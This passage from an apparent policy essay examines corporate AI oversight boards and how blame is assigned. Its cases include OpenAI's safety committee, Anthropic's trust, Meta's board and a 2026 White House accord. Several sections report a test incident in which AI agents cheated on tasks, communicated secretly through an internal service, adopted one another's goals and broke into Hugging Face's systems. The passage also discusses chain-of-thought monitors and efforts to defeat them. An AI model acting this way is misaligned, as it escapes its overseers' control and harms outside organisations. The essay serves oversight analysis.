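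Elston and Wang found no significant difference in upheld complaints between the two groups before the reports, which makes it less likely that the criticised councils had just had an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway. The number of complaints that the ombudsman declined to investigate did not fall, so people had not simply stopped complaining. But the ombudsman chose which councils to criticise, possibly for reasons that the data do not capture.

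The improvement was also narrow. Elston and Wang found no significant improvement in hospital discharge delays or in the satisfaction of people receiving care and their families, outcomes the ombudsman was not judging. If a forum examines only how a board reviews product releases, the board may likewise get better at those reviews without paying more attention to internal tests.

The councils' directors of social care were no more likely to leave after a report, so the threat of dismissal probably does not explain the results. Embarrassment in front of colleagues might explain them, or the reports' detailed accounts of people the council had let down. Staff may also be more willing to discuss a mistake than to hide it when the stakes are low.

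The study did not compare mild criticism with punishment, so it does not prove that mild criticism works better. Elston and Wang mention research on American schools by Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, who found that states that only published report cards achieved very little compared with states that attached consequences to the results.

The councils also had direct control over the work that the ombudsman criticised. A public report showing that an oversight board had never asked about testing might have a similar effect, because the board could start asking. If the report instead condemned the board for a test it could not have stopped, the board would have nothing to correct and more reason to protect itself.

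## Oversight boards at AI developers and who was blamed

Few oversight boards at companies that build or use AI have been through a crisis. For each one that has, we can ask what formal powers it had, what happened when it acted or failed to act, and who was blamed.

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council had no power over Google's products and was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to remove one member, Kay Coles James, largely because she had opposed legal protections for transgender people. Another member resigned within days. Google abolished the council a little over a week after announcing it, before it had met.

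Critics mostly blamed James and Google, which had chosen all eight members. But some of the other members had to defend joining, although they had not picked their colleagues and had not yet given any advice. Google could have replaced one member and kept the rest. Instead it abolished the council, which ended the controversy but also meant that the council would never criticise Google's products.

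Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could only advise, but it published reports, and in 2019 Axon followed its recommendation not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools. Within days, Axon had paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members had resigned.

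Most of the blame went to Smith. Axon's board had voted against a much smaller version of his plan, so nobody could reasonably claim that it had approved the larger one. The members who left also explained why, but by leaving they gave up any say in what Axon did with the idea next.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

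The directors said they could no longer believe what Altman told them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If this is right, the board could not do its job while he stayed. Toner also said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. In an interview reported by Infobae in November 2026, she said that she would "of course" make the same decision again and that the directors had known it would be painful.

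Critics thought the board had used its power badly. In their letter, employees called the directors incompetent and complained that the board had never produced evidence for its accusation. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their authority, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. However, the firm was working for the board that replaced the old one, and OpenAI did not publish the full report.

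Both accounts could be largely true. The directors may have had good reasons to dismiss Altman and still have explained themselves badly, and it is fair to blame them for the explanation because they controlled it. It is harder to judge whether they were to blame for the employees' revolt, because many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have wanted Altman back however well the board had argued its case. But a careful board would have foreseen this.

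The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the dismissal last because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. The attempt also had lasting consequences for the nonprofit because, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, it set off the company's effort to restructure.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

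OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee six months after Altman's return. At first Altman helped lead the committee, which only made recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. In September 2024 he left the committee, and OpenAI gave it broader authority under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder described it as an independent supervisory body. Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* was more sceptical, because all the committee's members also sat on OpenAI's board.

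Descriptions of the committee's authority vary. A September 2024 board resolution made it responsible for safety practices in "model development and deployment". The resolution is unpublished, but the California Attorney General's memorandum quotes that phrase. A few months later, in an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a narrower role, in which the committee oversees "major model releases" and can delay one until its concerns are resolved.

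Delaware set its own conditions for the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) uses the broader wording and calls the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues". Both states say the committee can require safeguards "up to and including" halting a release.

So the committee's duty to oversee clearly covers internal training and testing, but it is less clear what the committee can order there. The phrase "up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the most drastic of several measures, and a milder one might be requiring monitoring during a test. If so, the committee could have required monitoring of OpenAI's cyber tests even if it could not cancel them.

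The committee's "effective approval right" over the company's actions might go further. The California memorandum applies this right to actions relating to safety and security "as described above", and the passage above covers development and deployment. That favours the broad reading, on which the committee could refuse to allow a test. But the memorandum also says the right should be consistent with practice before the restructuring, and the known practice concerned releases. Shortly after the two states announced their terms, Kolter said that they largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays of model releases", according to Fortune (2025). A request sounds weaker than a requirement, although he later testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

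| What the committee might want to do | Do the public documents allow it? |
|---|---|
| Review how OpenAI trains and tests models | Yes |
| Halt a release | Yes |
| Require safeguards during an internal test | Probably |
| Refuse or stop an internal test | Unclear, because the contract is unpublished |

The California Attorney General's office should know the answer to the last question, since the memorandum requires OpenAI to send the office the contract promptly. OpenAI could make the answer public by publishing the relevant clause.

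Some critics doubted that these powers meant much. When the states announced their terms, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter had declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The following May, he testified about two formal requests for delay, which is some evidence against Weissman's claim. The nonprofit's board had also tried to impose its judgement in November 2023, though that attempt hardly shows that its control was secure.

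### What the committee could have changed before the attack

The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee's power to veto releases did not help. Monitoring might have helped. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

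This estimate may be too optimistic, because it is based on monitors that OpenAI was using after the attack, when it knew much more about what to look for. But it suggests that the committee could have lowered the risk considerably by insisting on monitors for every internal test. It could have done this without canceling a test or knowing that agents were leaving one another messages.

The committee would have needed to discover that the cyber tests had no monitors, and it might not have learned this from an ordinary progress report. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, so managers could truthfully have described the monitoring as extensive.

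Other information did not reach everyone dealing with the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff responding to an alert on 27 June linked the activity to agents using an internal software service as a message board. Yet when the same service crashed a week later, the people leading the response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. A part-time committee that relied on their reports therefore had little chance of finding out.

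This is a fairly good excuse for not foreseeing the particular attack, but it does not excuse the committee if its members failed to ask which tests the monitors covered.

After the attack, the committee took on a more visible role. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that outside advisers were helping with a thorough review, "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson repeated this three days later, while outside AI executives were demanding more details. It makes sense for a safety committee to supervise such a review, but if the review should cover what the committee knew and did before the attack, the committee has an interest in the findings.

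OpenAI did not mention the committee in its August account of the incident. It promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the existing rules had been unclear. It did not say whether the committee would have any role in those decisions.

### Blaming the company and its executives

Most of the blame went to OpenAI itself. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. In the press, Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others.

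Critics disagreed about which executives were responsible. Branch wrote in July that the decisions behind the tests had "presumably landed on Altman's desk". Two months later, the New York Times story carried by DT Next described the two employees whose emailed warnings executives had set aside. It also cited staff who said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. This may reduce his share of the blame for particular decisions, but a chief executive can choose to be involved in security, or at least to check on those who are.

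The article also reported complaints from independent security researchers, who said OpenAI had at first disregarded them when they found flaws that exposed employees' messages and users' chat logs. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, said OpenAI took such reports seriously and had acted immediately on the flaws, but acknowledged that its security practices needed to improve faster.

The article also prompted one of the clearest calls to hold OpenAI's directors liable. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argued that OpenAI should replace its management, and that the board should be "held liable for allowing this mess to proceed" if it did nothing. The board has the power to replace executives, but keeping them would not by itself meet Delaware's test of bad faith.

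### Blaming the models

OpenAI attributed the attack partly to the models' behaviour. In its August account, it said that the models cheated on their tasks, persisted with ones that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. It called this behaviour "misaligned", meaning not what OpenAI intended.

Nguyen and colleagues think this language helps the company. Words such as "rogue" imply that a model has its own intentions, and investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up "building the company's defense for it". They would rather begin with managers' decisions. They count about nine weeks between OpenAI first noticing a problem and stopping the experiments. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were involved but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and it found a last copy still running on 29 July.

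In Feier and colleagues' experiment, people escaped more punishment by delegating to a machine than to a person, which gives some reason to share this worry. But OpenAI blamed its own practices as well as the models. It admitted that it had not applied its strongest safeguards to all internal tests, and that weaknesses in its handling of early warnings had contributed. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' view that the attack depended heavily on people's choices.

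Investigators still need to understand the models' behaviour to prevent another attack. According to OpenAI, attempts to cheat by probing for hidden files and testing the limits of tools became more common during one training run, and the training then reinforced them. Managers chose that training too, so explaining why a model misbehaved doesn't have to excuse them.

### Outside partners

The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a program made by the software company JFrog. OpenAI's technical report describes the flaws as previously unknown and says OpenAI reported one of them to JFrog two days after the service crashed. JFrog was responsible for the flaws, but OpenAI decided to let the agents use Artifactory, gave many of them the same login details, and restarted the tests after the first break-in.

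METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR acknowledged that it had not examined how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The two nonprofits might have attracted blame if people had taken their report as a verdict on the whole company, but an outside evaluator that states such limits is harder to blame later for missing a danger it was not asked to look for.

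### How little blame the committee got

The safety committee drew little blame. *Not For Private Gain* came closest to criticising it, by questioning whether the committee was exercising robust oversight and saying that the nonprofit "ultimately must answer" for its handling of the incident. But much of that report asks OpenAI for information, and it presents the lack of staff as a failure to support the committee. Marcus criticised the board in general. California's lawsuit named none of the committee's members.

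Several factors may explain why the committee drew less blame than Altman and OpenAI. Few people have heard of the committee, while Altman is famous and OpenAI has far more money to pay damages. Journalists could report on emails to executives but had no record of the committee's discussions. Under Bartling and Fischbacher's formula, people who had never expected the committee to stop a test would assign it no responsibility.

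OpenAI did not publicly blame the committee either, so the committee was not a scapegoat. It may instead have received too little blame. If it neglected powers it had, it has escaped deserved criticism because few people know about it.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. He had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and then headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk within a year, and 15% within three years, that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he thought OpenAI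 could reduce it significantly if it did what the situation required.

Christiano's reputation could reassure people who know nothing about what the committee checks. He tried to limit that effect by writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

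Christiano's standard is a sensible way to judge a company, but it is hard to apply to the committee. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot verify its behaviour and can judge it only by results, which depend on many other people. The standard is therefore also a reason for the committee to publish more about what it does.

His appointment may help with two of the committee's weaknesses. His statement mentions only the nonprofit's board, so he may be the second director, after Kolter, who doesn't also sit on the company's board. The terms agreed with the two states required a second such director by late October. He also brings expertise in the kind of failure that led to the attack. He bears no blame for an attack that happened before he arrived, but as the committee learns more about the danger, it will be less able to plead ignorance if there is another attack.

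### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. A week later, the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the safety committee and two other bodies at OpenAI. They said they were writing to these bodies because the bodies were responsible for overseeing safety.

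OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking "clear policies" on handling sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak and suspected the researchers of passing information about its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face logs. OpenAI's security officers looked at the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

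OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company defended its investigation as thorough.

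The researchers deny leaking anything, as does Greenblatt, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and had removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the matter within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

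A central disagreement is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the letter says the company was still developing them during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could strengthen its case by naming the rules each researcher broke, though it may have legal reasons not to. The disappearing messages may have contained evidence that would have helped either side, which makes the dispute harder to settle. Nguyen and colleagues call it "telling" that OpenAI dismissed people who had raised alarms, but the timing does not establish why they were dismissed.

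Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, the dismissals could leave the committee less informed, because it needs employees who are willing to contradict what managers report. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations.

The researchers did not accuse the committee of anything. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to make sure people could still monitor its models' reasoning, and to say clearly how staff may work with outsiders. In November, OpenAI partly met the first request through agreements with four assessors.

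It is unclear what the committee did about the letter. Its members could ask to see the evidence in confidence and then say publicly whether safety concerns had played a part in the dismissals. That seems to fall within the committee's duty to review safety practices and would not require the power to stop a test, so lack of control would be a weak excuse if it did nothing.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

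Anthropic's trust appoints directors of the company, a power that OpenAI's safety committee lacks. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that directors chosen by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. That majority could presumably replace the chief executive or forbid a dangerous test. The trustees cannot do either directly, and they see less of the company than its directors do.

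The trust may also be less secure than it looks. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Yoshino and Lemos call these override powers "little-understood" and note that the trust's governing agreement is not public. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, they could face a revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023, and shareholders might have a legal means of winning it.

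Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. In Leaver's model, short terms make overseers worry more about their reputations. But Anthropic planned for the trustees to elect their own successors, so the company would have no direct say over who stays.

We know little about how the trust has acted in a crisis. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Meta's models did too. The trust seems to have attracted even less blame than OpenAI's committee, which is reasonable if the trust could affect testing only by choosing good directors. But those directors had direct authority over the company, so it would be fair to ask them whether they knew how Anthropic was isolating its tests.

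### Meta's Oversight Board

The board that rules on content on Facebook and Instagram has a much larger public record. Board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos say that it has issued more than 200 decisions on whether particular content should stay up, and that these decisions bind Meta. It has also made more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of them.

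The figure is encouraging, but it gives the same weight to a small change of wording and a major change of policy, and it combines full and partial adoption. The board may also avoid recommending things it expects Meta to refuse. And 200 binding decisions are very few for a company that removes millions of posts.

Yoshino and Lemos say their board is "far from perfect", but they think AI developers could learn from it. They recommend that an oversight body have funding the company cannot take back, members the company cannot remove without cause, and published decisions the company must reply to. These features would make it easier to judge a board by its conduct, because outsiders could compare its decisions with what the company did.

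Meta can still make its most important decisions without its Oversight Board. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful content. The board could not reverse these changes, but it later criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and for not saying whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. Nobody could fairly blame the board for Meta's decision, though the board would have deserved some blame if it had said nothing.

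The board has also refused to make a decision that it thought belonged to the company. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely and asked the board to rule on the suspension. Facebook stood to gain from the referral, because any outcome would anger either Trump's supporters or his opponents, and they might blame the board instead of the company. In May the board upheld the initial suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one. It wrote that Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case. The board gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

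## What an independent AI safety board would face, and what could protect it

Few people blamed OpenAI's safety committee for the attack on Hugging Face, partly because few people had heard of it. A more prominent board might be less fortunate. Suppose an AI developer set up an independent safety board, with members from outside its management and a public mission to keep its models under control. The argument that this board would become a scapegoat has five premises:

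1. The public would read the board's existence as a promise of safety.
2. The board's powers would miss some of the stages at which harm arises.
3. The developer would control the board's information.
4. Others would gain by moving blame to the board.
5. The board would have few allies.

If people expect a board to provide safety but it lacks the power and information to do so, they will blame it for more of a disaster than it caused. If executives or politicians benefit from this excess blame, the board is by definition a scapegoat, and it will struggle to correct the record without allies. The people who design a board can reduce each of these problems, though usually with some trade-off.

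### The White House Accord as a test case

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main provisions. Each company promised to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment and keep them from hacking other systems;
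- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all these people, receives their reports and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

The word "ensure" makes the committee answerable for a result. Fixing a fault in an AI system takes engineers and often delays a product, and the committee controls neither the engineers nor the schedule unless the company lets it.

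| What the committee would need to do | Does the Accord provide for it? |
|---|---|
| Receive reports from internal teams and outside auditors | Yes |
| Find out what the reports leave out | Perhaps, if overseeing includes inspecting |
| Order a repair, or halt work until someone makes it | Not mentioned |
| Tell the public that a problem remains | Not mentioned |

The Accord does not require the other companies to give a committee the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has. A defender of the Accord could reply that directors already have such powers, because corporate law puts the board in charge of the company and lets it delegate authority to a committee. But a committee without delegated authority has to persuade the rest of the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so directors who overruled him could lose their seats at the next election.

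The duty is also easy to satisfy because it covers only problems that someone has identified, so a committee that hears of few problems has few to fix. It would be better to make the committee responsible for looking for problems, ordering the company to fix the serious ones, and disclosing any it refuses to fix.

The Accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. If legislators copied the Accord's wording, they would give committees a legal duty to ensure repairs without the authority to order them.

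The Accord also leaves the content of the audits open. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

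### What the public thinks a board has promised

The Accord's stated aims include giving customers and the public greater confidence in AI systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Zuckerberg wrote the next day that it should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended". Anyone who believed him could reasonably ask, after a disaster, what the committees had been doing.

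People have overestimated AI overseers before. METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, once had to explain that it should not be seen as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work as informal pilots and research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. If people mistook this for an audit, they would probably expect even more from a body called a safety board.

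However, the public may be less trusting than it was. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones responded with *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and many AI researchers were just as critical. Under Bartling and Fischbacher's formula, a board that everybody considers useless would get little blame. But distrust protects a board poorly, since a board that nobody respects will also have little influence over the developer. The sceptics also follow AI closely, whereas many other people will first hear of a board when it fails.

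The obvious remedy is to state the board's duty more narrowly. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, insisted on something similar, the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential. A board could likewise publish a yearly list of the models and stages of development it reviews and those it does not.

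A narrower duty has drawbacks. Attackers might use the list to find where a company's checks are weak, so the board would have to leave out some details. Few people may read the list. The board might also drop work it could do, so it should narrow its duty only where it lacks the power or expertise, and it should name whoever is responsible for the rest.

### Harm that comes before a release

Developers have tended to build their safety boards around releases. In 2023, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, beginning with GPT-4. The board did not decide whether to train such models. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage risk, because they can be dangerous earlier. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from an internal test.

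A veto over releases gives a board some influence over what happens earlier. If the board announced that it would not approve any model tested without monitors, managers who want to sell the model would have a reason to switch the monitors on. But this doesn't work for a research prototype that the company never plans to sell, and the board can use the veto only after the risky test is over.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware went further by having OpenAI's committee oversee development as well as releases. To make such a duty workable, a developer could require the board's written approval for the most dangerous internal tests, such as a test of hacking ability without monitors. A committee that meets quarterly would otherwise be unable to respond to an attack that unfolds over a weekend, so the developer could also let a single board member pause any test for three days,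 until the others can meet.

Reviewing sensitive tests would take a lot of the board's time. If a developer ran 500 a year and the board spent two hours on each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time job. Reviewing only the riskiest 25 would take 50 hours, but someone would have to choose them, and that person would probably work for the developer. A board with more power also deserves more of the blame when it makes a mistake, so some candidates may prefer to serve on a weaker board.

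### Who controls the information

Outsiders who investigate a developer depend on it to hand over the evidence. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI looking into the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the work took six days over three visits, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The gaps may not have been deliberate, since the researchers praised the access they ended up with, but a less persistent team might have missed them.

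Anthropic has also kept important evidence from the public. It asked its own model, Claude, to review part of one of its risk assessments, and the review criticised Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer, but this criticism went against the company's interest.

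Embedded assessors are the main attempt so far to solve the problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI developers, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to its internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

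The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Its sources are NDTV, thezvi, and two UA.News summaries of TechCrunch's reporting, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
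| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Agreed models, data and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information with METR | OpenAI chooses them, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can question in public | Confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

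The other agreements at OpenAI are even narrower. According to thezvi, METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine tests of how models behave after training, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

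Anthropic does not give every evaluator METR's terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve publication by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. It is developing a middle tier of evaluators who could publish without approval but would see less than METR does.

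### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

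Both companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. The concern is reasonable, since evaluators may work for several developers and can be careless or have information stolen from them. METR disclosed in August that it had two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public models, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

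Critics reply that OpenAI has not delivered what it promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team.

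The critics seem right that this is not employee-like access, but the assessments still have value. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities, work they could do without reading everyone's messages.

The limits matter more for a board than for a researcher. Thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. A safety committee most needs to know this, because managers have the strongest reason to misreport it. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover Anthropic's practices.

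Even METR's team at Anthropic may be too small. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom bank regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong or missing important details.

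### What a refusal to confirm reveals

One of the more useful terms in these agreements lets Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said. Apollo can also explain how a refusal limits its conclusions.

Readers learn less from a refusal the more often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. For example, employees might tell Apollo 100 things, 25 of them damaging to OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm 60% of the damaging statements and 20% of the harmless ones, it refuses 15 of each. For a reader, a refusal then raises the probability that the hidden statement is damaging from 25% to 50%. If OpenAI declined every request, the probability would stay at 25%.

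Assessors should publish the number of requests and refusals as well as the individual cases. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have broad access and independent control of their findings.

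A board could apply the same rule to itself by publishing what it asked managers for, when they answered and what they refused. But readers may then treat every legitimate secret as a sign of guilt, and managers may answer more cautiously if they expect their answers to be published. The board could reduce both problems by publishing after a delay and describing confidential requests in general terms.

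Redactions in a public report need not apply to the board. Under the Accord, a company's committee receives reports from the company's outside evaluators, so it should insist on the full versions and on speaking to the evaluators without managers present. If it accepts only the public version, it will have little basis for complaining later that the company withheld information.

### Whether anyone gains by blaming the board

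Executives and politicians could both gain from blaming a board. Executives could say that an independent body had reviewed their safeguards. Politicians who had let the companies regulate themselves could say that the committees had failed the country. The Accord makes this easier because, at least on paper, it gives each committee the final say on whether identified problems get fixed. Facebook's referral of Donald Trump's suspension to Meta's Oversight Board showed that a company may hand over a decision when it expects any answer to be unpopular.

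But the record so far mostly contradicts this part of the argument. OpenAI did not blame its committee for the attack on Hugging Face. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. A developer that blamed its own safety board would also remind people that it had designed the board.

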